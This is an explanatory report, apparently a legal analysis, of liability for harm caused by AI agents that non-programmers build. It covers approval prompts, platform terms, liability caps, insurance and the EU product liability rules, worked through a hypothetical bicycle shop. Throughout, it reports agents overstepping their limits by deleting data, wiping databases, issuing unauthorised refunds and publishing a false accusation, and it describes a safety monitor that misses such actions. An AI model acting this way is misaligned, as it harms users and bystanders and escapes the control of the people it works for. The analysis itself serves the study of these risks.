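The check also makes mistakes. Anthropic reports that an earlier version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. In most of the missed cases, it identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) does not authorise an agent to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic warns that the check does not replace careful human review of high-stakes systems.

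In October 2026 the company announced that it would make the check the default in most Claude apps, which people use for much more than programming. Its published test results cover only Claude Code. The check may be less good at spotting other harmful actions, such as a refund that should not be issued, than at spotting dangerous commands.

A visible error can also make people more careful, but only briefly. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants caught half of the hidden mistakes when the previous task had failed an automatic check, but only one in 11 when one correct task came in between. This suggests that rare, well-timed warnings could work much better than constant ones. *Let the Agent Do It?* proposes that requests should also show whether an action can be undone, so that a lay builder would at least know when to slow down.

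Zheng and colleagues recommend that builders pay for the model with prepaid credit and keep no card on the account. The service stops when the credit runs out, so the bill cannot exceed the prepaid amount even if nobody is monitoring the workflow. Unlike most precautions, this one is as easy for someone without engineering training as it is for an engineer.

### Whom people blame

American juries decide many negligence cases, so public attitudes can affect who pays. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) describes experiments in which people judged who had caused a harm involving AI. When the researchers added a developer to the story, participants rated the human user as less of a cause, while their ratings of the AI barely changed. They judged the developer about the same whether it had ignored safety test results for profit or never run any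 tests. A builder sued alone may therefore do worse than one sued together with the platform.

Research summarised in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) found that people hold both developers and users responsible for harm caused by machines, but expect developers to pay more. The paper's own experiment compares how mock jurors divide fault when they can and cannot assign some of it to the AI. An agent has no money, so if jurors assign it 40% of the fault, either somebody else has to pay that share or the victim goes without it.

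The paper also mentions the "moral crumple zone", researcher Madeleine Clare Elish's term for how blame can fall on the nearest human operator, even one who had little control. Someone who clicked "approve" is easy to blame, and jurors who have never answered fifty such requests in an afternoon may overestimate how carefully they would have read the last request.

### What the user should have known, and what the platform should have designed for

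Builders should know the risks that come from their own work. The bicycle shop owner can see without understanding software that "deal with refund requests" sets no upper limit, because deciding how much to refund is part of running a shop. The owner should also know that an agent with access to a customer's only copy of a photo archive might delete it. After the widely reported incidents of 2025 and 2026, it is hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen that risk.

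The evidence gives much less support for blaming a builder who approved one bad request among dozens, or who did not know that a typed instruction could disappear. Courts can still find these mistakes careless, even if most people make them. But when 86% of professional testers approve a clearly dangerous command, a platform cannot reasonably rely on a lay builder's approval as its main protection.

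The case against platforms is strongest when they have data on how users respond to approval requests. A company that sees users approve 97% of requests knows that a click is poor evidence of an informed decision, and it can change the default. A small open-source project may have no such data. The evidence is less clear about which design a platform should have chosen, because most of the successful tests involved programmers and the strongest results come from a company testing its own product.

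The log of the disputed approval could help a court decide who is responsible. If the shop owner got only one request that morning, and it was "Refund €6,400?", they should have stopped the refund. But most of the responsibility belongs to whoever designed the request if it was "python3 setup.py" and came after fifty others.

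## What platform terms and insurance policies say about who pays

A court may blame whoever designed a misleading approval request. But most builders accept a contract before they see their first request, and these contracts generally make the builder responsible for whatever the agent does.

### The terms side by side

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), which the company updated on 13 November, make users responsible for an agent's actions, messages and purchases. Users must supervise the agent in a way "appropriate to the task and its potential consequences", which includes setting limits and reviewing what it does. Someone who goes to bed while an agent negotiates, as Heyneman did, would probably fall short of this duty. If an agent pays for the wrong thing, the user must take that up with the bank or payment provider.

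Under Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), users are responsible for all "Actions", such as processing data or operating other software. Users also accept that Actions may not "operate as you intended" and that they should not rely on one without independently confirming its accuracy. This advice is reasonable for an answer, which the user can check before using it, but makes little sense for a deletion, which can only be checked after the files are gone.

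Microsoft (2025) made users of its Copilot assistant "solely responsible" for actions and their consequences. The same document described Copilot as being for "entertainment purposes only", although it also covered shopping and automated tasks. Microsoft called the phrase "legacy language" in a statement quoted in TweakTown's *Microsoft's Copilot terms say it's for 'entertainment purposes only'*. The company has since removed the phrase, according to Collab365's *Microsoft drops entertainment warning from Copilot terms of service*.

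Google's general terms cover most of its consumer services and make users responsible for what they do with their accounts (Google, 2026). Its terms for businesses are more specific. Customers of *Gemini Enterprise* are solely responsible for configuring and supervising their agents, and for "all actions they perform".

The table compares the American consumer terms of these four companies with OpenClaw's licence.

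| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Microsoft Copilot | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | January 2026; agent section November 2026 | October 2025 | July 2026 | October 2025 | Standard open-source licence |
| Who answers for the agent | User | User | User, for use of the account | User alone | No rule |
| Duty to supervise | Yes, in proportion to the task | Confirm accuracy before relying on it | None specific to agents | Check information before acting | None |
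| Warranty | None | None | None, unless a service's own terms give one | None | None |
| Liability cap | 12 months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | 6 months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | 12 months' fees or $200, whichever is greater | One month's fee, or $10 if free | No liability at all |
| Who must indemnify the company | Businesses | Everyone | Businesses | Everyone | Nobody |

An indemnity is a promise to cover the other side's losses, here mainly from claims by outsiders. Microsoft's cap comes from its general services agreement, which also applies to Copilot. ConductAtlas (2026), a website that tracks terms like these, recorded a newer version of Anthropic's consumer terms in October 2026. Microsoft has also revised its Copilot terms, so details in those two columns may have changed. A later Microsoft rule, which ConductAtlas recorded in September 2026, bans using its AI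 services "without appropriate human oversight" for actions that could seriously affect somebody's finances or legal position.

The similarities predate these agents. In *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026), pairs of readers reviewed the November 2025 terms of six AI services, including the four in the table. All six made users solely responsible for both what they typed in and the output, and none explained how a user could control the output. None clearly described the service's features or promised any level of quality, which makes it harder to claim for breach of contract because the customer has few promises to point to.

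### The same account at home and at work

Whether somebody counts as a consumer can matter more than which company they choose. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* set no fixed cap on the company's liability to consumers in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), Switzerland and the UK. OpenAI accepts responsibility for losses that result from its breach of the terms, or that were reasonably foreseeable when the consumer signed up. The consumer can sue in a local court under local law.

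An addendum takes much of this away from anyone who uses the same product for business. It restores the indemnity and the cap of 12 months' fees or $100, and it sends disputes to courts in San Francisco under California law. A florist in Dublin is a consumer when asking the agent to choose a birthday present, but the addendum applies when the florist asks it to answer a customer's complaint, even though the price is the same.

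Builders who run OpenClaw may accept a business contract even if they don't run a business. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* govern API keys, the passwords that let another program use the company's models, and state that the services are "not for consumer use". Someone who uses such a key to sort the family's email has therefore accepted commercial terms. Under European consumer law, a person's status depends on what they were doing rather than on what the contract calls them, so this builder could still claim to be a consumer. But the contract sends disputes to an arbitrator in Dublin, and arguing over consumer status would take time and money.

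Anthropic's British consumer terms prohibit any business use. They cover personal subscriptions, including use of two Anthropic agents, Claude Code and Claude Cowork, through those plans. A shop owner in Leeds who uses a personal plan to handle refunds therefore breaks the contract.

Each connector can add another contract. OpenAI's users add outside apps at their own risk, and OpenAI tells them in capital letters not to enable an app unless they know and trust it and have read its terms and privacy policy. Someone who makes a custom connector in ChatGPT, even just to link a shop's calendar, also accepts an agreement written for OpenAI app developers, though few lay builders would describe themselves as developers for doing this.

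### What the bicycle shop could recover

The bicycle shop pays €30 a month. If its hosted platform caps liability at 12 months' fees, the shop can recover at most 12 × €30 = €360, or 5.6% of the €6,400 the agent wrongly refunded. A six-month cap would reduce that to €180 (2.8%), and a one-month cap to €30 (about 0.5%). If the mistake happened in the shop's second month, it would have paid only €60 in fees, so a $100 minimum would be worth more than the fees.

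The cap is also only an upper limit. To recover anything, the shop would have to show that the platform broke the contract or was negligent, which is difficult when the platform promises so little in the contract. It would also have to show that the contract covers its kind of loss, and many business terms exclude indirect losses and lost data. The refunds are probably a direct loss, since paying the wrong people is the natural result of a faulty refund agent, but the platform could dispute that. Anthropic's American consumer terms go further, excluding all damages, including direct ones, and capping whatever a court might still allow.

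Even a good claim may not be worth bringing. An hour or two with a lawyer could cost the shop the whole €360, and an arbitrator in another country would cost far more. OpenAI's American terms exempt individual claims in small claims court from compulsory arbitration, which is probably their most useful provision for somebody who has lost a few hundred dollars.

### How the customer's claim could come back to the shop

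The €360 cap does not bind the customer who lost the photo archive, because a contract generally cannot take away the rights of someone who is not a party to it. That customer can claim the €900 recovery cost from the shop, or try to claim it from the platform if the law gives them a basis.

If the shop's contract includes a broad indemnity, like the one OpenAI requires from businesses, the shop may have to pay when someone wins a claim against the platform.

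1. The customer sues the platform for €900.
2. The platform loses and has spent €3,000 on lawyers (an assumed figure).
3. The platform demands €3,900 from the shop under the indemnity.
4. The shop can still recover no more than €360 from the platform for its own losses.

The customer's rights are intact, but the shop pays to honour them. If the shop paid the whole demand and recovered the full €360, the refunds and the photos together would cost it €9,940.

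Anthropic, the model provider, requires its commercial customers to defend it against outsiders' claims related to data the customers supplied, and the liability cap does not apply to that obligation. If someone brought a claim against Anthropic over the photo archive, and the platform had supplied the archive to Anthropic's model, Anthropic could seek recovery from the platform, which could then seek it from the shop.

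These indemnities have limits. Google's covers only unlawful use or a breach of its terms, and the shop owner may have done neither. Anthropic's commercial indemnity does not apply to the extent that the claim arises from Anthropic's own fraud, wilful misconduct, breach of contract or violation of the law. California courts are also reluctant to make one party pay for the other's active negligence unless the contract clearly provides for it. There seems to be no public case of an AI company using such a clause against a small customer, and doing so over €900 would be bad publicity, but the shop would still have to take the demand seriously.

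### A refund of zero dollars

OpenClaw is free, so its users have no fees to recover. In 2026, a user who had run it on confidential financial documents asked its creator, Peter Steinberger, for a refund. The user complained of wrong figures, made-up data and contradictions in papers for a company's board. According to Claw Times, which retells a Business Insider report, the user had spent more than eight hours setting up the program and further hours correcting the results. Steinberger offered to return everything the user had paid for the program, but the user had paid nothing.

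A commenter replied that many countries give people remedies for damage, so the request was "not as silly as it sounds". Steinberger pointed to OpenClaw's MIT licence, which lets anyone use, copy and change the program. The program comes "as is", and its authors accept no liability for any claim. n8n, an automation program that people can run on their own server, adopted a licence with a similar disclaimer in 2022.

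Steinberger has the better argument, because making volunteers pay for every misuse of free software would probably leave the world with much less of it. European law is largely consistent with this view. The EU's consumer rules on digital content generally do not cover open-source software that people get without paying, and German lawyers often treat such software as a gift, which makes the giver liable only for intent or gross negligence. The user's main loss, working time, would also be hard to recover through negligence law because it is a pure economic loss.

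The user probably did pay somebody, though, because Claw Times describes the request as one for a "token refund", and tokens are the units of text that model providers charge for. If the user ran OpenClaw on a paid model, the money went to the company behind that model, whose terms are unlikely to promise refunds for poor results. The free program came without a warranty, and the paid model probably did too. Another commenter suspected that OpenClaw itself had written the refund request, and Steinberger thought that "very likely".

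### Unfair terms in Europe and Britain

Under a 1993 European directive, a standard term does not bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it causes a significant imbalance between the parties to the consumer's detriment. The directive's list of terms that may be unfair includes those that inappropriately limit a consumer's rights when the company fails to perform. The rest of the contract normally remains in force.

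Pandit and colleagues argue that the terms they studied are probably unfair by this standard. Their best point is that the user alone answers for the output but can only control it by rewording the request, while the company trains the model, adds hidden instructions and filters the results. That argument is even stronger for actions the user has no chance to check first. However, the researchers studied only documents, and a court would look at one term and one consumer's circumstances. It might well accept a clearly worded cap that leaves a reasonable amount to claim.

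Courts in the EU generally have to disregard an unfair term rather than revise it to make it fair. A company that caps its liability at €100 therefore risks having no cap at all, which may help to explain why OpenAI gives European consumers a more moderate clause than it gives Americans.

Britain kept similar rules after leaving the EU, now in the Consumer Rights Act 2015. Anthropic accepts responsibility there for foreseeable losses, up to six months' fees or £100, whichever is greater. But it does not limit some liabilities, including liability for breaching paying subscribers' right to a service that is of satisfactory quality and fit for its purpose. A subscriber whose agent deleted the family photos could argue that the claim concerns this right, so the cap does not apply.

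The Act also has a provision that fits deleted files especially well. If digital content from a trader damages a consumer's device or other digital content, and reasonable care would have prevented the damage, the trader must repair it or pay compensation. A term restricting this right would at least have to pass the fairness test. An agent on a company's servers may count as "digital content" or as a service, which comes under different rules.

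None of this directly helps the bicycle shop, because it is a business. EU law mostly leaves small businesses to national rules, which vary widely. German courts also review standard terms between businesses and usually reject exclusions of liability for gross negligence. The EU's Data Act may help a little, because it protects businesses from some unfair terms about data imposed by another company, including terms that exclude liability for intentional acts or gross negligence. The shop would have to show that the dispute was about a duty concerning data, which is easier for the deleted archive than for the refunds. Separately, some victims can claim under European product liability law, which manufacturers cannot exclude by contract.

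### What American courts will enforce

American courts are more willing to enforce a liability cap, particularly against a business, as in Mortenson v. Timberline. A consumer can argue that a term is unconscionable. In California, whose law governs several of these contracts, the consumer must show some unfairness both in how the company obtained their agreement and in the term itself. A take-it-or-leave-it contract is usually enough to show a little unfairness in how the agreement was obtained, but unfairness in the term itself is harder to show when the product is cheap and carries a clear warning.

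California limits what a company can exclude. A section of its Civil Code dating from 1872 prevents a contract from exempting anyone from responsibility for fraud or wilful injury. In 2025 the state's Supreme Court applied this rule to clauses that only limit damages, in a dispute between a barbecue sauce company and its former manufacturer. The court also said the rule does not stop parties from limiting damages for an ordinary breach of contract, which is what most claims against a platform would be.

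Gross negligence lies between carelessness and intent. *City of Santa Barbara v. Superior Court* (2007) concerned a girl with developmental disabilities who drowned at a city summer camp after her mother signed a form releasing the city from liability. California's Supreme Court held that the release could not cover gross negligence, which it described as a lack of even scant care or an extreme departure from ordinary standards. Google's terms expressly set no limit on liability for gross negligence.

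A platform that fails to foresee a new kind of mistake has been careless at most. It would be much closer to gross negligence if it had received repeated reports of agents wiping live databases and still let them do so instantly. Railway's conduct probably falls short of gross negligence, because there was only one known warning and the repair was quick. A claimant would also need the platform's internal messages to show what it knew, and a claim worth a few hundred dollars seldom justifies the cost of getting them.

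Few legal decisions address AI terms. In Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice*, the lawyer Oliver Roberts called OpenAI's change to its rules on legal and medical advice "just a shift in liability" and doubted that anyone could know whether it would be enough.

### Why companies want caps, and whether they need such low ones

A company that charges everyone €30 a month does not know whether a customer's agent is sorting recipes or preparing papers for a board, but the customer does, and can keep a backup, check the work or buy insurance. Without a cap on the company's liability, a careful customer who sorts recipes would help pay for the losses of a reckless company director. Anthropic states in its consumer terms that it would not offer the service on those terms without the liability limits.

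Suppose a platform has 10,000 customers like the bicycle shop, and each year one in 200 loses €6,400 through the platform's fault. Compensating all 50 in full would cost €320,000, or €32 per customer, which would raise the annual price of €360 by about 9%. But if a single customer lost €5 million, compensating that customer would add another €500 per customer, more than the annual subscription.

The platform has a good reason to exclude the €5 million loss and a much weaker one to exclude the shop's. A cap of €10,000 would exclude nearly all of the €5 million loss and still cover the shop's. If the platform worried that customers would stop taking care, it could have them pay the first few hundred euros of any loss, as insurers do. The accident rate here is invented. A platform with a much higher rate would have to charge more, which would give it a strong reason to make its agent safer.

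AI companies already accept open-ended risk for copyright infringement. Anthropic defends its paying business customers against claims that Claude's output infiringes copyright, and its liability cap does not apply here. OpenAI makes a similar promise to businesses, but the promise lapses if the customer disabled or ignored OpenAI's safety features. The companies cannot foresee how people will use this output either, but business customers worry about copyright and can switch to another provider.

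A platform could make the same kind of promise about agents and pay for a wrongful deletion or refund unless the user had turned off the safeguards. Loyal Agents, a project that surveys AI companies' terms, points out that a company selling an agent can accept limited duties of this sort even if the model provider accepts none. The promise would need careful wording. OpenAI's copyright protection also lapses when the customer combines the output with other companies' products, and a similar exception for agents could exclude most self-built workflows, which mainly connect such products.

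### What insurance is likely to cover

A general liability policy is a business's basic insurance against claims from outsiders, typically for injury, property damage and some other wrongs, such as defamation. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard exclusions for generative AI, drafted by Verisk, a company whose wording much of the industry uses. One version removes cover for injury, property damage and defamation arising from generative AI. A narrower version removes only cover for defamation and similar wrongs. The exclusions are optional, so cover may differ between similar businesses. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader exclusion for professional and directors' liability policies, which applies to almost any use of AI.

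These exclusions matter most in a case like the attack on Scott Shambaugh. A small business whose agent published a false accusation might once have expected its insurer to pay for a lawyer, unless somebody in the business knew the accusation was false. A business whose policy contains the exclusion probably cannot expect that now.

Older gaps in coverage matter more for the bicycle shop. The €6,400 is the shop's own money, and liability insurance pays only what a business owes to others. Crime insurance covers theft and fraud, but the customers who got refunds may not have deceived anyone. The photo archive may not be covered either, because many liability policies cover only damage to tangible property, and standard American wording expressly excludes electronic data from that category.

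A cyber policy is more promising. It may cover the cost of restoring data, though some policies cover only attacks and others also cover accidental deletion. It is also the obvious policy for the email that exposed 1,100 addresses, since it usually pays for legal advice, notifying the people affected and defending against their claims. Whether it can also pay a regulator's fine depends on national law. A small shop may well have no cyber policy, or may have said on its application that only staff could reach customer data. A wrong answer there can give the insurer a reason to refuse the claim.

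Home insurance is narrower still. The liability part of an American home policy covers injury and damage to tangible property, and normally excludes business activities. Cover for defamation is often an optional extra. Heyneman's promise of $31,000 would have been a contractual debt, which these policies generally do not pay. An insurer would probably refuse to defend Andrew if a court found that he had intentionally removed a stranger from the gym's waiting list.

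Insurers have also begun to sell cover for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla introduced a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that covers losses when an AI system performs worse than expected. The same year, a San Francisco startup called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company began combining insurance for agents with a safety standard and audits. These products are mainly for companies that build AI or use a lot of it. Underwriters want test results and records of past failures, which the bicycle shop doesn't have.

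The hosted platform has both, or could get them. It could buy one policy for all its customers and add the premium to the subscription, which would spread the loss as the €32 does in the example. The insurer would also have a reason to require spending limits and delayed deletion before issuing the policy.

Until platforms do that, a shop owner can ask the insurer in writing whether the policy covers mistakes by an AI agent, including accidental deletion and payments to the wrong person. A good policy could pay far more than the platform would. The insurer could then usually take over the shop's claim against the platform, but it would have no better rights than the shop had, so the same €360 cap would apply.

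## The European Union's new product liability rules

The customer whose photo archive the bicycle shop's agent deleted never agreed to the platform's €360 cap. From 9 December 2026, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) may also give that customer a claim that no contract can cap. It replaces rules from 1985 and makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products, including software, even without proof of carelessness. As a directive, it requires member states to pass matching laws of their own.

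The shop itself gains little from the Directive, which compensates only individuals, not companies, and only for some kinds of harm. The Directive may also create a risk for the shop, because its definition of "manufacturer" includes anyone who makes a product for their own use.

### Software, components and updates

Under the new rules, software is a product whether it runs on a customer's computer or on a company's servers. The recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, give AI systems as an example of software and treat their developers as manufacturers.

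The rules do not treat information as a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that printing a harmful health tip did not make a newspaper defective. A chatbot's wrong answer about fares might fall outside the rules for the same reason, whereas an agent that deletes a file causes damage by what it does, not by the information it gives. An OpenClaw skill is harder to classify because it may be only a page of instructions in English, which looks like information, but the agent acts on it much as a computer runs code.

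A component is anything, physical or not, that somebody builds into a product or connects to it. This includes a "related service", which is a digital service without which the product could not perform one of its functions. An AI model that a platform reaches over the internet is probably either software or a related service. If the platform chose the model and a defect in the model makes the agent defective, the platform and the model provider are both liable. The model provider can escape liability by proving that the fault lay in the platform's design or instructions. It might argue that the platform should have put a confirmation step between the model's output and the customer's files.

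A platform is also liable for defects in components that other companies connect with its consent. Under the recitals, a company does not consent merely by making a connection possible, recommending a brand or failing to forbid a component. But a television company that advertises a video app as part of its television remains liable for defects in the app, even if the buyer has to download it from somebody else. A platform resembles the television company if it advertises a menu of connectors, but not if it only lets builders paste in the address of any outside service.

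Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by showing that a defect probably arose after they put the product on the market. They cannot use this defence if the defect comes from software under their control, including an update, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. A manufacturer keeps control for as long as it can supply updates, and a company that runs a hosted platform can change its program for every customer overnight.

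In the official reasons for its bill to implement the Directive, the *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), the German government also concludes that if the manufacturer still had control of the product when the damage happened, a court judges the product by the safety expectations of that day. In that case, the manufacturer of a platform launched in 2024 could not rely on what people expected of agents in 2024.

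### What makes an agent defective

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Poor quality is a matter for contract law. The OpenClaw user who wanted a refund for wrong figures in board papers had a bad tool, but it was not necessarily unsafe. Since people can claim compensation under the Directive for destroyed private data, safety presumably includes leaving their files intact, though courts have not yet confirmed this.

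Several parts of the test favor lay builders. A court must consider reasonably foreseeable use, including misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances. The recitals give the example of a machine operator who loses concentration. Approving an agent's fiftieth request of the afternoon without reading it is a similar lapse, and a platform that sees users approve nearly everything would struggle to argue that it was unforeseeable. The court must also consider the needs of the intended users, so a platform advertised to people who cannot code should be safe for them. A warning is not enough to make an otherwise defective product safe.

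The rules also take into account other products that people can be expected to use with the agent. An email agent that is harmless alone may become dangerous once it can reach a shared folder, and a platform that encourages the combination has to allow for that. Under the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour is also liable for the harm this behaviour causes, which largely rules out the excuse that nobody told the agent to do it.

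Not every mistake is a defect, however. A platform can argue that the public knows agents sometimes misread requests and so cannot expect perfection. A later improvement, such as Railway's decision to extend its two-day delay, would also not be enough to show that the earlier version was defective.

A manufacturer also has a defence if no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while it controlled the product. After the deletions of 2025 and 2026, a platform would struggle to use this defence for an agent that can wipe files instantly. Finland excludes the defence altogether, according to the law firm Reed Smith's survey of national laws, *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

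### Which losses count

The Directive covers three kinds of damage:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for work
- destruction or corruption of data that nobody uses for professional purposes

The rules draw an odd distinction between property and data that serve both personal and business purposes. If a defective product ruins a laptop that a florist uses at home and in the shop, the florist can claim for the laptop but not for files on it that were also used for the business. The drafters excluded such files because they feared too many lawsuits over data. A family photo that also appears on the shop's website is probably excluded.

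The Directive covers lost money only if it follows from one of the three kinds of damage, and it does not cover invasions of privacy. It would therefore have done almost nothing for the people in the incidents of 2025 and 2026. Lemkin and PocketOS lost business data, Heyneman owed money, the stranger in Melbourne lost a place on a waiting list, and Shambaugh's complaint was about his reputation. Summer Yue comes closest to a covered loss, if the agent permanently deleted private emails.

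An agent that controls household devices could cause more of the damage that the Directive covers. If it turned off the heating in January and the pipes burst, the owner could claim for the damaged floors. Januschewsky (2026) points out in *Neue Produkthaftung* that the new rules drop the €500 deduction that the old rules applied to property damage claims.

### Proof when the company holds the logs

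Someone who has never seen the platform's logs would find it nearly impossible to prove a defect and its link to the damage, so the Directive shifts some of the burden of proof.

1. The claimant presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible.
2. The court orders the company to disclose relevant evidence, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. It can protect trade secrets, and it can require the company to present the material in a form that the claimant can understand.
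3. If the company does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.
4. If the company complies but proof is still excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely.

Under the recitals, someone suing over an AI system does not have to explain how it works to benefit from the fourth step. Reed Smith reports that Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that would make this step easier to reach. The wording could conflict with the Directive, which generally forbids stricter or more lenient national laws.

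A court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. The recitals' example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes. An agent that deletes a photo archive while processing refunds is arguably similar, but the platform would argue that the shop's settings allowed the deletion. In every case the company can try to rebut the presumption.

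### Several companies, careless victims and contracts

When several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them, and the companies then divide it among themselves. A manufacturer that uses a small software company's program as a component can agree in advance not to recover compensation from that company. This agreement does not affect the victim's claim.

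A third party's carelessness, including a lay builder's, does not reduce what a liable company owes the victim. If a defect in the agent and the shop owner's vague instruction both contributed to the loss of the photos, the platform still owes the customer the full amount.

The victim's own carelessness can reduce or defeat the claim. The recitals mention a person who negligently fails to install an update that would have prevented the damage. A builder who loses private files after paying no attention to a clear request to confirm the deletion might face the same argument. A court would have to decide how much attention it was reasonable to expect, and the evidence on approval requests suggests that the standard should be low.

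No contract can limit or exclude liability to the injured person, and national law cannot cap it. The caps in the platforms' terms therefore have no effect on these claims. But the ban protects only the injured person, so a platform may still be able to pay the victim and then use an indemnity to recover the money from the business that ran the agent.

### Free software without a manufacturer

The Directive does not apply to free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. In principle, this exemption includes software from non-profit organisations. The Directive does apply if the supplier charges for the software, or takes personal data and uses it for anything beyond improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability.

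OpenClaw probably qualifies for the exemption, since a non-profit foundation looks after it and charges nothing. This would be less certain if the foundation began selling related services. Januschewsky, who is not a lawyer, doubts that the exemption covers a free tool on a company's website, because the business context may matter more than the price. That seems right, since the Directive covers commercial products that companies give away.

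The exemption protects only the volunteers. A company that builds OpenClaw into a commercial product is liable for defects in the free code as well as its own. The provider of a paid model may also be liable if the model is defective. But if the model worked properly and the fault lay in OpenClaw, a person who runs it at home may have nobody to claim against under these rules.

### Which countries are ready

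The deadline for national laws is 9 December 2026. In late summer, Reed Smith counted only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as having finished theirs. Twelve other countries had drafts, and there was no known public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Germany has since finished its law, which parliament passed on 8 October and the government published on 27 October, according to Januschewsky. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, calls the law the first comprehensive revision of German product liability law since 1989. On 4 December, Austria had a draft but no government bill in parliament.

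Late implementation hurts victims because a person generally cannot rely on a directive against a private company until national law implements it. Courts must interpret existing law in line with the Directive where possible, but they cannot override a statute that plainly excludes lost data. The law of the victim's own country usually applies if the product was on sale there. For a few months, a customer in Munich may therefore have a better claim against the same platform than a customer in Vienna.

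The new rules cover products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. The original text covered products that reached it after 9 December, while the old rules applied only to products from before 9 December, so products launched on that day fell under neither. The European Union corrected the mistake in May 2026.

This cut-off is hard to apply to hosted platforms. EU product law normally goes by the date a company first supplied the individual item, but all of a platform's customers use the same running program, which may have been online for years. An update counts as a new product if it is a substantial modification. Agent platforms add major abilities so often that most will probably come under the new rules before long, though early claimants may have to argue about the date.

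### When a builder becomes a manufacturer

Under the new rules, anyone who develops a product is a manufacturer, even if they make it only for themselves, so a parent who builds an agent to watch for school emails might be one. But manufacturers are liable only once they have placed the product on the market or put it into service in the course of a commercial activity, so the parent is not liable under these rules.

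A business that builds its own workflow may be liable. "Putting into service" means the first commercial use in the EU of a product that nobody had placed on the market before. Suppose the shop owner asks an AI model to write a refund program and runs it on customers' files. The owner has developed software and used it commercially, so the Directive's wording seems to make the owner liable even without fault.

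Januschewsky, who builds desktop tools with Claude Code, takes the opposite view because nobody else uses the tools and they never reach the market. Januschewsky does not consider that a product can also be "put into service", which does not require another user. Still, the recitals' examples of putting into service are lifts, machinery and medical devices, and a court may hesitate to extend the rule to a small firm's office software.

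Most lay builders choose a model, connect their accounts and type an instruction, without writing a program. The Directive has no test for whether this creates a new product. On a hosted platform it probably does not, because the company sells a program for customers to configure, and configuring it is using the product, much as writing a formula is using Excel. This argument gets weaker as the builder adds scripts, home-made connectors and parts from different suppliers. Eventually the combination does something that none of the suppliers designed or tested, and the builder is the only person who could be called its manufacturer.

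A builder can also become a manufacturer by substantially modifying somebody else's product without that manufacturer's consent and then supplying it or putting it into service commercially. Product safety law decides which changes are substantial. For consumer products, the EU's General Product Safety Regulation exempts changes that consumers make for their own use. Where safety law sets no threshold, the Directive requires both of the following:

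- The change alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee.
- It creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk.

Ordinary configuration probably does not meet the first condition, because a company that sells a tool for building agents must expect customers to connect accounts and write instructions. Rewriting the program to remove an enforced confirmation step is much more likely to meet both conditions. The recitals treat a change in risk as enough, but the articles take precedence. Someone who has made a substantial modification can still avoid liability by proving that the damage came from a part they did not change.

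The rules are clearer when someone sells an agent. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company that sells an agent under its own brand is liable for harm to people even if it was not at fault, but is not liable for lost money. The same applies to a lay builder who turns a successful workflow into a small business.

| What the builder does | Liable as a manufacturer? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
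| Runs an agent on the family's email | No | No commercial activity |
| Configures a hosted agent for a shop | Probably not | Configuration is probably just use of the platform |
| Runs a home-made program on customers' files | Possibly | The first business use may put it into service |
| Builds OpenClaw workflows and sells them to other shops | Yes, if the workflow is defective | Commercial supply, including the free code inside |
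| Sells another company's agent under the shop's name | Yes, if the agent is defective | The seller presents itself as the manufacturer |

The result in the fourth row is harsh on a self-taught consultant, who would answer for code that strangers wrote and the consultant may be unable to read. But the consultant's customers are no better able to check the code, and the consultant earns money from the sale.

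### The refunds and the photo archive

The Directive does not cover the bicycle shop's €6,400 because it is pure economic loss. It would still be pure economic loss if the shop belonged to a sole trader rather than a company.

The customer's photo archive is different because it belongs to a private person. Recovering it cost €900, and the Directive expressly covers the cost of restoring data. If the customer had kept a free backup, there would normally be no financial loss to compensate. National law decides whether someone can also claim for the distress of losing photos permanently.

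The platform may object that the archive was "professional" data because it was in a shop's business folder. The Directive does not specify whose purposes count. Looking at the injured person's use would make most sense, as the German government does when explaining the similar rule for property. But the claim fails if the customer is a photographer who sells the pictures.

The hosted platform is the obvious defendant. The model provider may also be liable if a defect in the model made the agent defective. If these companies are outside the EU, the customer can also claim against an importer or an authorised representative inside it. It is unclear who counts as the importer of a program that runs on American servers, though a European subsidiary that sells the subscriptions would be a reasonable candidate.

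To prove the claim, the customer could start with the shop's records, which show that the files existed and that the agent deleted the archive while working on refunds. Those records should be enough to ask the court for the platform's logs. The customer would then argue that an agent for small businesses should not be able to delete unrelated files permanently without a delay or an enforced confirmation step. The platform might reply that the shop had granted permission to delete. If the court still found a defect, the shop's carelessness would not reduce the €900, but the customer's failure to keep another copy might.

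The customer probably cannot hold the shop liable as a manufacturer, because the shop only configured a hosted product. A claim for breach of contract or negligence would be more promising and might also be cheaper, since the shop is nearby and the customer would not need to prove a software defect.

### The 1,100 addresses

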